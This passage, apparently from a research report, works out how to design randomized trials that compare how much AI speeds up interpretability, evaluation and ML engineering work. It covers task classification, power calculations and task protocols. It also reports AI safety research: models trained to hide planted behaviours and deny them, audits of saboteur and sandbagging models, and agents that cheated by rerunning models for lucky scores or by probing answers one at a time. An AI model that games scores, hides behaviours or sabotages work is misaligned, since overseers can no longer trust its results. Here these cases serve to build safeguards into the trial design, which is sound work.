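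### Classifying tasks before assignment

A trial that compares fields should fix its categories before anyone sees results, starting with a written rule for each. The rules could go by what a finished task produces:

- Interpretability tasks produce a claim about what happens inside a model.
- Evaluation tasks produce a test of a model's behaviour, or a result from one.
- ML engineering tasks produce a change to code, data or training that makes a model more capable or efficient.

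Under these rules, a researcher who writes 500 lines of code to find out which internal signals accompany flattery is doing interpretability, even though she spends most of the day programming. Each rule should come with a few examples, as Merali's definition of agentic tasks did, and with some borderline cases.

People outside the trial should apply the classification rules, using only the description the researcher wrote before assignment. They should not know who wrote it or how much time the researcher expects AI to save. Two people can classify every task independently, and a third can settle disagreements. Publishing how often the first two agreed, corrected for chance, shows readers how clear the boundary between safety and capabilities work is.

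If researchers classify tasks after doing them, AI use could affect the classification. For example, a trial might have ten interpretability tasks in each condition, five that take 4 hours and five that take 8, with or without AI. If an agent writes the code for the shorter tasks in the AI-allowed condition, researchers may later classify those tasks as engineering. The tasks still classified as interpretability would then average 8 hours with AI and 6 without, a time ratio of 1.33, even though AI didn't change how long any task took.

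The next step is stratified randomization, which here means randomizing each person's tasks separately within each category. If a researcher lists four interpretability tasks and a separate coin flip decides each one, there is a one-in-eight chance that all four end up in the same condition, and the experimenter then can't use them to estimate how AI affects her work. Stratifying guarantees two tasks in each condition. The experimenter can also pair tasks with similar forecasts and randomly choose one of each pair for AI.

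This requires long enough lists. Becker and colleagues randomized their first 25 issues in blocks (small groups with a set number in each condition), but switched to simple coin flips because developers' lists were too short. Collecting each person's whole list before assigning anything would help. If someone has only one task in a category, the experimenter can pair it with a similar task from a colleague in the same field. Participants should learn their assignments only after their lists and forecasts are final, since someone who knows the condition of one task in a pair can work out the other.

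Finally, the team should publicly register its analysis plan before the trial starts, including the category rules, the main comparison, the scale and the regression. Three fields allow three pairwise comparisons for each outcome, so a team that measures several outcomes without a plan can easily find a comparison that looks striking. Becker and colleagues divided familiar from unfamiliar issues so that the two groups would be roughly equal in size, which is the kind of choice a plan can fix in advance.

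#### Mixed tasks

Some tasks belong to two fields. A researcher may have to make a training run more efficient before she can study the model it produces. If the two parts have separate endpoints, she can list them as separate tasks. Both parts should then go to the same condition, because code that an agent wrote for the first part could speed up the second.

If she can't divide a task, she could put it in a third category, "mixed". The experimenter randomizes these tasks like the others but leaves them out of the main comparison. A secondary analysis can include them by replacing the 0 or 1 for category with the share of the work that outsiders judge to be interpretability, such as 0.6. The regression then estimates the difference in speedup between a task that is entirely interpretability and one that is entirely ML engineering, assuming the log of the time ratio changes linearly with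 the share.

Putting mixed tasks into the two main categories tends to hide differences. If the true time ratios are 0.50 and 0.75, and a fifth of the tasks in each category really belong to the other, the ratio of time ratios falls from 1.5 to about 1.28. But dropping mixed tasks has a drawback if they make up much of a field's work, so the trial's results should be published with the number of hours these tasks account for.

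### Category is not random

Even if every task were classified correctly, interpretability tasks would still differ from ML engineering tasks in more than subject. They may be longer, involve less code or have results that are harder to check, and the people who do them may have less practice with AI. Any of these differences could change how much AI helps.

AI speedups may differ between fields partly because some involve more programming. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reports a field study in which developers used AI in 54.6% of development-heavy tasks but in only 27.4% of all the tasks they documented. The study did not randomize, and using AI more does not necessarily mean benefiting more from it. But if researchers behave similarly, AI will have more opportunity to save time in whichever field involves more programming. Chan and colleagues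 also argue that, in trials comparing people working with AI against AI alone, long, ambiguous tasks favour collaboration, while well-defined tasks that people can split into parallel pieces favour AI alone.

Bansak (2017), in *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators*, distinguishes treatment effect heterogeneity, where a treatment's effect differs between groups, from causal moderation, where the characteristic defining the groups causes that difference. Researchers often confuse the two. In his example, a training programme for civil servants works better in towns that have more of them. This finding is enough for officials deciding where to offer the programme. But if they are considering hiring more civil servants to make the training work better, they need to know whether staffing is the cause, since other differences between the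 towns may explain the pattern.

A randomized trial can support the first kind of claim about research fields, for example that AI saves more time on ML engineering tasks than on interpretability tasks, as researchers currently do them. It can't show that the field itself causes the difference. It is hard to say what that would mean, because nobody can turn an interpretability task into an ML engineering task while keeping its length, share of coding and difficulty the same. For most purposes, it is more useful to ask which features of the work account for the difference.

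### Two remedies

One way to investigate is to adjust for the features. Outsiders could rate each task's code share and ease of checking before assignment, and the researcher's forecast gives the task's length. A short test could measure each person's skill with AI. Measuring the features before assignment matters because AI can change some of them, most obviously the share of working time a researcher spends on code.

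The regression needs the product of the AI condition and each feature, as well as the features themselves. In an earlier example, AI halved the time for tidy tasks, did nothing for open-ended ones, and appeared to help ML engineering about 1.4 times as much as interpretability because ML engineers had more tidy tasks. A term for tidiness alone would allow for tidy tasks being shorter or longer, but would not remove the gap between the fields. Adding the product of the AI condition and tidiness would remove it, because that term allows AI to help more with tidy tasks in either field.

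Bansak proposes a procedure that handles this automatically. The analyst splits the tasks by condition instead of by field, then estimates how much longer interpretability tasks take than comparable ML engineering tasks in each condition. If they take 10% longer without AI and 32% longer with it, the adjusted ratio of time ratios is 1.32 ÷ 1.10 = 1.2. The analyst can use any standard method to find comparable tasks, because random assignment gives both conditions a similar mix of tasks.

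The procedure assumes that the analyst has measured every feature that matters and that the fields overlap on those features. Both assumptions are hard to meet. If every ML engineering task is at least 60% code and no interpretability task is more than 50% code, there are no comparable tasks, and the regression is only extrapolating. A plot of each feature by field would reveal such a lack of overlap.

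The other remedy is to have the same people do both kinds of work. Differences in skill with AI then largely cancel out, including those that no test would measure. But the tasks still differ, and few people are equally experienced in both fields. METR's first trial suggests that AI helps more with unfamiliar work, so a difference in experience could look like a difference between fields. For example, AI might give people a time ratio of 0.60 in their own field and 0.40 in the other, whichever field is theirs. If all the participants are ML engineers, the ratio of time ratios for interpretability over ML engineering is 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67, so AI seems to help interpretability more. If they are all interpretability researchers, it is 1.5. Recruiting equally from both fields and averaging the logarithms of these ratios gives the correct answer of 1.

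| Comparison | Question it answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | Does AI speed up one field's current work, done by its current researchers, more than the other's? | Participants withhold more tasks in one field |
| Adjusted for features | Does AI help more in one field when the tasks and researchers are alike in the features measured? | Features that nobody measured, or fields that barely overlap |
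| Same people do both | Does AI help the same person more with one kind of work than with the other? | Unequal experience in the two fields |

The unadjusted comparison matters most for the balance between safety and capabilities. If interpretability researchers get less from AI because they have had less practice with it, their field still falls behind. The other two comparisons help show why the gap exists and whether training or better tools could close it.

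### When the fields differ only in their mix of work

Code share alone could produce a large difference. Suppose AI makes coding three times as fast in every field and changes nothing else. If coding takes up 70% of the time in ML engineering and 40% in interpretability, the results are:

| | Time with AI, as a share of time without | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| ML engineering | 0.70 ÷ 3 + 0.30 = 0.53 | 1.88 |
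| Interpretability | 0.40 ÷ 3 + 0.60 = 0.73 | 1.36 |

The ratio of time ratios is about 1.38, even though AI is exactly as good at interpretability code as at any other code. For forecasting whether safety research will keep up, this is a real difference between the fields, because ML engineering does speed up more. But it doesn't show that AI is worse at interpretability.

The cause of the gap also affects how it will change as AI improves. If the gap comes only from the mix of work, better coding tools would widen it. Even instantaneous coding could make ML engineering at most 3.3 times as fast and interpretability 1.7 times, which would raise the ratio from 1.38 to 2. If AI instead learned to speed up everything else threefold as well, both fields would be three times as fast and the gap would disappear. But if the ratio is 1.38 because AI writes poor code for interpretability tools, better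 coding tools might narrow the gap.

To tell these cases apart, a trial has to record how people spend their time. It has to measure each field's original mix of work on the AI-disallowed tasks, because AI changes the mix. In this example, coding falls to 44% of the remaining time in ML engineering and 18% in interpretability. Comparing the hours spent on code in each condition then shows how much faster coding became in each field. Those hours have to include prompting an agent, waiting for its code and checking it, or the trial will count that time as saved. Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings using 27 activities, which is detailed enough for this, but labelling is slow and they did it for only 29% of the hours in their trial.

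## Working out how many tasks and researchers are needed

Before recruiting anyone, a designer can calculate how large a difference between fields a planned trial could detect. The calculation depends on how much completion times vary after adjusting for the forecasts, which can be estimated from the width of the confidence interval in METR's first trial. The calculations below start from that interval but were not published by METR, and they use assumed values for anything that no trial has measured.

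### How noisy task times are

METR's 95% interval of +2% to +39% runs from 0.020 to 0.329 in natural logarithms. It extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so the standard error is the interval's width, 0.309, divided by 3.92, or about 0.079. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, an informal reanalysis, gets almost the same figure, 0.080.

When half of the tasks allow AI, the standard error of the overall effect is

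*SE* = 2*σ* / √*N*

*N* is the number of tasks, and *σ* is the standard deviation of log completion times around the regression's predictions. With 246 tasks, *σ* is 0.079 × √246 ÷ 2, or about 0.62. (The actual split of 136 to 110 hardly changes this.) If the regression predicts a typical time of 100 minutes for an issue, the issue has about a two-in-three chance of taking between 54 and 186 minutes.

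### Detecting a difference between fields

A trial has 80% power for an effect if it would produce a statistically significant result 80% of the time when the effect is real. With the usual 5% two-sided test, this requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach the significance threshold and another 0.84 so that 80% of estimates pass it. The standard error in METR's trial was 0.079 in log terms, so the trial had 80% power to detect an effect of 2.8 × 0.079 = 0.22, which is an overall speedup or slowdown by a factor of about 1.25.

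To compare two fields of equal size, the analyst estimates AI's effect in each field from half of the tasks and subtracts one from the other. Halving the tasks multiplies each standard error by √2, and subtracting multiplies it by √2 again:

*SE* of the difference = 4*σ* / √*N*

With 246 tasks, the standard error is 0.158. Multiplying by 2.8 gives 0.44 on the log scale, so the smallest detectable ratio between the two speedups is about e^0.44, or 1.56. If AI made ML engineering twice as fast, a trial of METR's size could reliably detect a smaller speedup in interpretability only if AI made that work less than 1.3 times as fast.

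The same formula gives the number of tasks needed for any ratio. The costs below assume Becker and colleagues' rate of $150 an hour and tasks that average two or twenty hours across both conditions.

| Factor to detect | Tasks needed for an overall effect | Tasks needed for a difference between two fields | Cost of the comparison, two-hour tasks | Cost of the comparison, twenty-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
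| 1.1 | 1,320 | 5,290 | $1.6 million | $15.9 million |
| 1.25 | 240 | 965 | $290,000 | $2.9 million |
| 1.5 | 73 | 292 | $88,000 | $880,000 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 | $30,000 | $300,000 |

At twenty hours each, 965 tasks would take one person about ten years of full-time work. The costs exclude judges, computing and AI subscriptions. Paying researchers $50 an hour would reduce the costs by two-thirds, but METR probably discouraged some people from taking part when it lowered its pay to that rate.

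These figures also rest on the optimistic assumption that research tasks are as predictable as fixes to familiar code. If *σ* were 0.6 in ML engineering and 0.9 in interpretability, detecting a ratio of 1.25 would take about 1,470 tasks. Taking more of the tasks from interpretability, the noisier field, would reduce the total by only about 4%.

### The fourfold and sixteenfold rules

A difference between a treatment's effects in two groups is called an interaction. The table shows that detecting an interaction takes four times as many tasks as detecting an overall effect of the same size. *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) found the same factor in simulated medical trials, and found that interactions smaller than a fifth of the overall effect need at least 100 times the sample.

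Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, assumes that a typical interaction is half the size of the overall effect. An interaction as large as the overall effect would already need four times the sample, and halving its size quadruples that to 16 times. Suppose AI reduces task times to 57% of their unassisted length in ML engineering and 72% in interpretability, a ratio of 1.25. About 60 tasks would be enough to show that AI saves time on average, but it would take 965 to show that it saves more in one field than in the other.

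The factor of 16 depends on that assumption. In a follow-up with the same title, Gelman (2023) points out that if a treatment works in only one of two equal-sized groups, the interaction is twice the average effect, and detecting either takes the same sample size. So if AI greatly speeds up ML engineering and does nothing for interpretability, a fairly small trial could show the difference.

A trial that is too small is also likely to exaggerate any difference it finds. With 246 tasks and a true ratio of 1.25, the chance of a significant difference is about 29%. *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes, Whitely and colleagues, 2004) gives the same figure for an interaction as large as an effect the trial can detect with 80% power. An estimate has to reach about 1.36 to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction would overstate the true ratio, putting it at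 about 1.5 on average.

Finding no difference would be just as hard to interpret. If the 246-task trial estimated a ratio of exactly 1, the 95% interval would run from 0.73 to 1.36. With 965 tasks and the same estimate, it would still run from 0.86 to 1.17.

#### Unequal fields and a third field

The comparison is less precise when one field has far fewer tasks than the other, because the smaller field contributes most of the error. For example, a comparison of the 40 machine learning issues in METR's first trial with the other 206 could reliably detect only a ratio of about 1.8 or more between AI's effects in the two groups.

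Adding evaluation work as a third field of the same size raises the total from 965 tasks to about 1,450. Using a stricter significance threshold for each of the three comparisons, to keep the chance of any false positive at 5%, raises the total to about 1,930. A designer who can't run that many tasks could name one comparison as primary and treat the other two as exploratory.

Disallowing AI on only a fifth of tasks, to reduce refusals, would raise the requirement for two fields from 965 to about 1,500.

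### When AI helps some people more than others

The calculation so far assumes that AI changes everyone's speed by the same factor. Suppose instead that the log time ratio varies across researchers with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the typical time ratio is 0.80, about two-thirds of researchers have ratios between 0.59 and 1.08.

Let *τ* be this spread between people and *k* the number of people in each field, with nobody working in both. The variance of the estimated difference becomes

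*SE*² = 16*σ*²/*N* + 2*τ*²/*k*

With 246 tasks and eight people per field, the first term is 0.025 and the second is 0.0225. Including the second term raises the standard error from 0.158 to 0.218 and the smallest detectable ratio from 1.56 to about 1.84. That ratio is still slightly too low, because with only 16 people an exact test would require a ratio of about 1.93.

Having each person do more tasks would reduce only the first term. Even if each of the 16 people did thousands of tasks, so that the experimenter knew exactly how much AI helped each of them, the detectable ratio could not fall below about 1.52, because the eight people from each field might still not be typical of it.

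The second term matters only if the claim extends beyond the participants. A designer who treats the participants as fixed, as METR did, could keep the figure of 1.56. But a company judging whether its safety research will keep up also needs to know about its other researchers.

#### How large the spread might be

The spread of 0.3 is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. A spread of 0.2 would lower the detectable ratio from 1.84 to about 1.69, and a spread of 0.5 would raise it to about 2.3.

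TFD's reanalysis of METR's second trial used a model in which AI's effect could vary between developers. It does not report the spread of those effects, but it estimated an average speedup of 7% and a maximum of 25% for any one developer. That range seems narrow for a spread of 0.3 among 57 people. However, such models pull individual estimates towards the average, and the developers who gained most from AI may have refused to take part.

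Before fixing the size of a new trial, a designer could use METR's public data to estimate how much AI's effect varies from person to person. Reinhart (2025) uses the data from METR's first trial in a teaching exercise, *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, and asks students whether their model should let AI's effect vary by developer. The estimate would be rough, and the effect might vary more among researchers than among programmers, so planning for a range of values would be sensible.

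#### More people or more tasks each

With a spread of 0.3, several combinations of people and tasks give 80% power to detect a ratio of 1.25. Becker and colleagues also paid each developer for up to five hours of calls, surveys and preparing the task list, so each extra participant adds a fixed cost. The table is based on five such hours per person and two hours per task.

| Tasks per person | People in both fields together | Tasks in total | Cost |
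|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 1,250 | $560,000 |
| 15 | 122 | 1,830 | $640,000 |
| 30 | 90 | 2,700 | $880,000 |

Recruiting many people for a few tasks each costs the least in theory, even with the extra overhead. But interpretability researchers may be much harder to find than funding, in which case it makes sense to ask each one to do more tasks. The trial would still need at least about 57 people, however many tasks each one did.

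#### Having the same people do both kinds of work

How far differences in skill with AI cancel out when the same people work in both fields depends on the correlation between a person's AI benefit in one field and in the other. With 16 people who all do both and the same 246 tasks, the detectable ratio is:

| Correlation between a person's two effects | Smallest detectable ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 (the same people gain most in both fields) | 1.56 |
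| 0.5 | 1.63 |
| 0 (no connection) | 1.70 |
| Separate groups of eight, for comparison | 1.84 |

Even with no correlation, this design does better than separate groups, because each field's average covers 16 people instead of eight. With a correlation of 0.5 and 15 tasks each, 79 people would be enough to detect a ratio of 1.25, compared with 122 in separate groups. Those 79 should include equal numbers of specialists from each field.

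### Getting more from each task

Better forecasts are probably the easiest way to reduce the number of tasks needed. METR's forecasts had a correlation of 0.59 with actual times. If the same correlation holds for log times, raising it to 0.8 would cut the 965 tasks to about 530. An experimenter could try averaging forecasts from the researcher and a colleague, or asking for separate forecasts for each step of a task. But research may well be harder to forecast than bug fixes, and a correlation of only 0.3 would raise the number of tasks to about 1,350. The experimenter can measure the correlation in a pilot before choosing a sample size.

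A trial can also give the same tasks to several people, some of whom do each task with AI and some without. The analysis can then remove differences in difficulty between tasks. If these account for half of the remaining variance, the trial needs about 480 completed tasks instead of 965. But it then covers few distinct tasks, and AI may help with some much more than others. If each of the two fields has ten tasks and AI's effect varies between tasks with a spread of 0.3, adding participants cannot bring the smallest detectable ratio below about 1.46, unless the conclusion is limited to those twenty tasks.

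#### Pooling the fields

A hierarchical model estimates each field's effect partly from its own data and partly from the other fields' data, on the assumption that the effects are related. It pulls noisy estimates towards the average and leaves precise ones nearly unchanged. Gelman notes that the rule of 16 doesn't generally apply to such estimates. They can be more precise because the analyst has added an assumption about how much the fields are likely to differ.

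Suppose the 246-task trial finds a ratio of 1.5, and ignore variation between people. The analyst has to choose a prior, which describes which differences are plausible before seeing the data:

| Prior assumption | Estimated ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.10 to 2.04 |
| Fields could easily differ by a factor of 2.5 | 1.45 | 1.08 to 1.94 |
| Fields rarely differ by more than a factor of 1.5 | 1.28 | 1.01 to 1.64 |

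The third row has the narrowest interval, but only because the analyst assumed that large differences were unlikely. Two fields provide very little evidence about how much fields differ in general. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* shows how much such an assumption can matter in the extreme case of a single study. With a vague prior, the plausible results for other trials like METR's ranged from AI making people about eight times as fast to about eight times as slow. With a prior based on economics trials, the range shrank to from 2.4 times as fast to 2.8 times as slow.

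Pooling is more useful when a trial has many narrow categories, such as eight types of task within each field, because there are then enough categories to estimate how much AI's effect varies between them. It also makes the analyst less likely to highlight a category whose result was extreme by chance. For a main comparison between just two fields, the analyst should report the unpooled estimate first, then pooled estimates under more than one prior.

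#### Stopping early

A trial can also end early if the difference is large, but only under a rule the team set in advance. Testing for significance at the ordinary 5% threshold both halfway and at the end raises the chance of a false positive to about 8%. One common rule instead requires the estimate to be at least 2.80 standard errors from zero halfway, or 1.98 at the end. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5% and adds less than 1% to the maximum number of tasks.

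This rule would stop a 965-task trial halfway about 21% of the time if the true ratio were 1.25, and about 79% of the time if it were 1.5. It therefore saves a lot of work only when the difference is much larger than expected. Trials that stop early tend to overestimate the difference, because they stop when the estimate happens to be high.

Short tasks finish first, so a halfway analysis of whatever people have completed by then would contain too many short tasks. The team can instead assign tasks in two batches, each with the same mix of fields and forecast lengths, and run the analysis once every task in the first batch has finished or reached its time cap. At that point it can also recalculate *σ* without looking at which tasks allowed AI. If research times are noisier than METR's, the team can add tasks under a rule it wrote beforehand, without having seen whether AI helps either field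 more.

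## Setting interpretability, evaluation and ML engineering tasks

If experimenters set the tasks, participants can't withhold any, but the tasks in interpretability, evaluation and ML engineering have to take about equally long and have equally strict endpoints. One workable protocol has two tasks per field. In the first, participants look for something the experimenters planted. In the second, they test a claim, build something or reach a target. Each task should take a skilled researcher about four hours without AI and is capped at eight. Every task needs several versions, because no participant can do the same one twice.

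| Field | Task | Finished when | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find a behaviour planted in a model | The description is right, and a change to the model's internals at least halves the behaviour | Behaviours that arise by accident; deciding which models to investigate |
| Interpretability | Test a claimed internal mechanism | The participant correctly predicts at least 9 of 10 hidden interventions | Thinking of the mechanism |
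| Evaluation | Find the faults in a flawed evaluation | A list contains at least four of five planted faults and at most two false alarms | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Evaluation | Build an evaluation for a given behaviour | It separates hidden models with and without the behaviour, and two blinded reviewers accept it as valid | Deciding which behaviour is worth measuring |
| ML engineering | Find the faults in a training script | A list contains at least four of five planted faults and at most two false alarms | Problems that appear only in very large training runs |
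| ML engineering | Reach a target loss or training speed | The result holds up in two new training runs | Choosing a target worth reaching |

Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

### Interpretability tasks

Experimenters plant a behaviour by training a model to do something unusual, such as favouring one country's interests, and then training it not to admit this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models, covering 14 behaviours, and the code for making more. A trial should use the code to plant new behaviours, since participants' AI tools could find the published ones online.

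Sheshadri and colleagues tested an AI agent on these models but did not test people. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best additional tool. The scoring was generous because the agent could name ten candidate behaviours and needed only one to be right. Participants in a trial should be allowed only one answer. Some behaviours were also much harder to find than others. With chat alone, the agent found one in 60 of 64 runs and another in only 17 of 64. The experimenters should therefore pair versions of similar difficulty and allow AI on one of each pair.

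Exercises with people suggest that four hours can be enough, but only for some models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one researcher had two hours to classify five models, three of which his colleagues had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. He could consult about 2,100 test conversations that an automated auditing agent had already produced. He classified all five models correctly, while the agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. However, he does such audits as part of his job, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. No researcher attempted the exercise without the agent, so the results don't show how much time the agent saved. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team had 160 person-hours and then another 80 to classify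 five harder models. The team got one right in the first phase and two in the second.

With such a wide range, the only way to learn how long a version takes is to have a few researchers try it without AI before the trial. The designer can then keep the versions that took them between two and six hours, with the same limits in every field. Selecting versions by how well AI does on them would be a mistake, because dropping everything an agent can solve alone would remove the tasks where AI saves the most time, and probably more of them in one field than in another.

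The best way to do the planted-behaviour task may not involve interpretability. The agent in *AuditBench* did best with tools that send the model many varied prompts. Tools that read or change the model's internal activity raised its success rate from 40% to 47% on one group of models and made almost no difference on another. A participant who finds the behaviour by chatting with the model has done evaluation work. The endpoint therefore also requires an intervention, such as removing one internal signal, that at least halves how often the behaviour occurs on prompts the participant hasn't seen. The model's ordinary answers must stay about as good as before, because otherwise a participant could pass by breaking the model.

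In the second task, the participant receives a claim, for example that a particular internal signal causes the model to flatter its users. She can strengthen, weaken or remove signals and see what happens. When she thinks she knows whether the claim is right, she gives up access to the model and predicts whether flattery fell by at least half in each of ten interventions that the experimenters ran beforehand. If it did in five of the ten, someone who guesses at random will get nine or more right about 1% of the time. If she fails, she regains access to the model and gets ten new interventions at her next attempt.

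Researchers at Anthropic have checked explanations of models' behaviour in a similar way, by editing a prompt and measuring how the behaviour changed over 30 responses. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity predicted the results no better than agents that only read the transcript. The ten hidden tests should therefore change the model's internals rather than its prompt, because participants might pass prompt-based tests by reading transcripts, without testing the mechanism.

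### Evaluation tasks

For the first evaluation task, the experimenters take a valid test of a model and insert five faults. The answer key might be wrong for some questions, the scoring code might count a refusal as a pass, or a prompt might reveal the answer. In real work, reviewers can confirm a reported fault but can't confirm that none remain. Planting the faults largely solves this problem, though experts still have to check any other faults participants report, since some may be real.

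Participants shouldn't know how many faults there are. If a participant's list doesn't include enough of them, they should be told only that they haven't finished. That is still more help than a real reviewer gets, so the experimenters should also record how many faults each participant's first list contained. In the replication games, AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors, possibly because they stopped looking sooner. The experimenters could see a similar problem in the first lists, but might miss it if they looked only at completion times.

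The second task is to build an evaluation. The participant gets a description of a behaviour and writes the prompts, the scoring rule and a short argument that the test measures that behaviour. A program then runs the test on hidden models, some with the behaviour and some without. An agent described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* did this kind of work alone, and its tests separated the two groups of models in 88% of runs. Most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

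Participants with AI may therefore pass the program's check quickly, which makes the human reviewers more important. A test of flattery might separate the hidden models only because the flattering ones write longer answers, and it would then be useless on a model that flatters people briefly. Two reviewers, who don't know whether the participant had AI, read the prompts and the scoring rule and reject such tests. Including some hidden models that write long answers without flattery would catch some of these tests automatically.

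### ML engineering tasks

The first ML engineering task is designed to resemble the first evaluation task. Participants get a training script with five faults, such as code that feeds the model part of the data twice, and they finish under the same rule as in the evaluation task. If AI still saves more time on the training script than on the evaluation, the difference can't come from the form of the task or from a looser endpoint.

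For the second task, participants get a working but poorly tuned script and have to reach a target. The nearest published template is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), in which AI agents could train a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU at each attempt. Shorter runs would suit a trial with people better. Four 30-minute runs take up two of the four hours, so even an assistant that did everything else instantly couldn't bring the time ratio below 0.50 without also reducing the number of runs. With ten-minute runs, the limit is 0.17. The tasks in the other fields should involve about as much waiting, or the trial will partly measure differences in how long the experiments run.

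A lucky run can also reach the target. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases an agent had rerun the same model hoping for a higher score. A result should therefore count only if two new runs with different random seeds confirm it.

These agents were doing safety work, because their targets were scores on tests of deception, flattery and eight other failures. If the target were a mathematics score, almost the same task would be ML engineering. A trial designer could add both variants as an extra comparison, with the same model, script and time limits. A similar time ratio in both would suggest that AI is about as useful for safety training as for capabilities training when the work has the same form.

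### Choosing the question

In all six tasks, someone else has already chosen the question and decided what would count as an answer, so the tasks leave out the part of research that AI may help with least. The forum essay *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's distinction between research that tries to improve a clear number, normal science that gets feedback from experiments, and conceptual research, which relies on "just thinking about it". Reaching a target loss is research of the first kind, and testing a mechanism is the second. None of the six tasks is conceptual. A conceptual task might be to say what it would mean for a language model to lie. Only judges could assess the answer, and good judges might disagree.

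The designer can at least measure how much work the tasks leave out. Before the trial, participants could log two ordinary weeks and mark the hours they spent on work like any of the six tasks. If those hours make up 70% of the total in ML engineering but only 30% in interpretability, the trial covers much less of the work in interpretability.

Planning experiments is one part of conceptual work that might fit into a trial. An informal experiment posted online in 2026 tested how well seven language models could do this for AI safety papers. The models were given a paper's main claim, but not its other experiments, and proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments. An AI judge then counted how many of the hidden experiments they had proposed. Between them, the models proposed all eight of the hidden experiments for one paper but only two of seven for another, and the most capable models did not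 clearly do best.

The experiment covered only four papers, and a critic pointed out that it listed a model as having memorized a paper published two months after the model's release. The experimenter accepted the error and replaced the check for memorization. The critic also argued that researchers could justifiably take some papers in many directions, which makes it hard to grade a model by whether it picks the paper's experiments. A trial that used this task would have the same problem, and blinded experts would have to judge whether a participant's plan would settle the claim. No people attempted the task for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI helps researchers plan.

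### Who expects which result

The forum essay predicts that AI will speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Its author scored five areas of each on seven factors that might affect how much AI speeds them up, and took a weighted average. The capabilities areas averaged 6.45 out of 10 and the safety areas 5.21, mainly because capabilities research has clearer feedback. The scores combine ratings by AI models with the author's own judgements after about a week's work, and the author asks readers to treat the conclusions as tentative.

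One of the two most heavily weighted factors is whether an area is limited by computing power or by labour. This factor favours safety research in the essay's forecast, but it would matter much less in a trial that gives every participant enough GPUs for short experiments, so the last column below recalculates the averages without it.

| Area | Feedback | Overall score | Overall score without the computing factor |
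|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.9 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 3.6 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Better pre-training methods | 7.5 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Training and inference efficiency | 9.1 | 7.1 | 7.8 |

On these scores, a trial should find a larger gap between the fields than the overall forecast suggests. But using tasks with clear endpoints also removes much of the difference in feedback between the fields, which would narrow the gap. If AI helped equally with all six tasks, it would be fair to object that the trial had left out the hard part. A designer could test this explanation by also randomizing feedback. In some versions of a task, participants could check their progress against the scoring program as often as they liked, and in others only when they submitted. If AI saved much more time with frequent feedback in every field, that would support the essay's reasoning.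 Detecting this would take many more tasks, because it is another comparison between two effects of AI.

Some researchers at Anthropic also expect safety research to be harder to speed up. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that problems in alignment research are often "fuzzier" than those in capabilities research. Chen and colleagues worry that the most serious failures may show up only when an AI works for days, which would make each fix slow to test.

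The main counter-argument is that much of safety research also consists of coding and running experiments. The essay's scores partly support this, since interpretability and evaluations score slightly higher than pre-training research overall, and highest of all ten areas for having short tasks. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, cited in the essay, considers evaluations easier to automate than interpretability that depends on insight. If he is right, a trial that grouped the two as "safety" would hide an important difference.

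A reader of the essay argued that capabilities research will have slower feedback than alignment research. Once an AI can do most week-long tasks, its developers would need very long tests to see whether a change has improved it, while many alignment experiments would still take minutes or hours. The essay's author was willing to defer to the reader on this. But the prediction is about more capable systems, so a trial with four-hour tasks couldn't test it.

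These arguments are all plausible, but none is based on measured time ratios. The essay's reasoning seems stronger for research as a whole than for tasks like these six, where I am not confident which direction any difference would go in.

### AI working alone against people

The closest evidence comes from two studies by Anthropic researchers. Both compare AI agents working alone against people, rather than people with AI against people without it.

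Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. On their scale, 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

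This doesn't mean that AI makes alignment researchers several times as productive. The agents started with the researchers' code for the existing methods, were free to invent new ones, and worked far more hours than two people can in a week. Anthropic also says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, because success is measured by a single number.

The agents' ideas also worked less well in other settings. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while another made the results on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. The paper describes it as one of the top ideas and lists its original score as 0.78, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' "most effective" method and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment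 task* repeats that description. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested in production. Whichever method was tested, one failed attempt is weak evidence about the agents' other ideas.

Some agents also cheated by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answers. Participants' agents could do the same in a trial, so the experimenters should limit submissions and base the final result on data not used to score earlier submissions.

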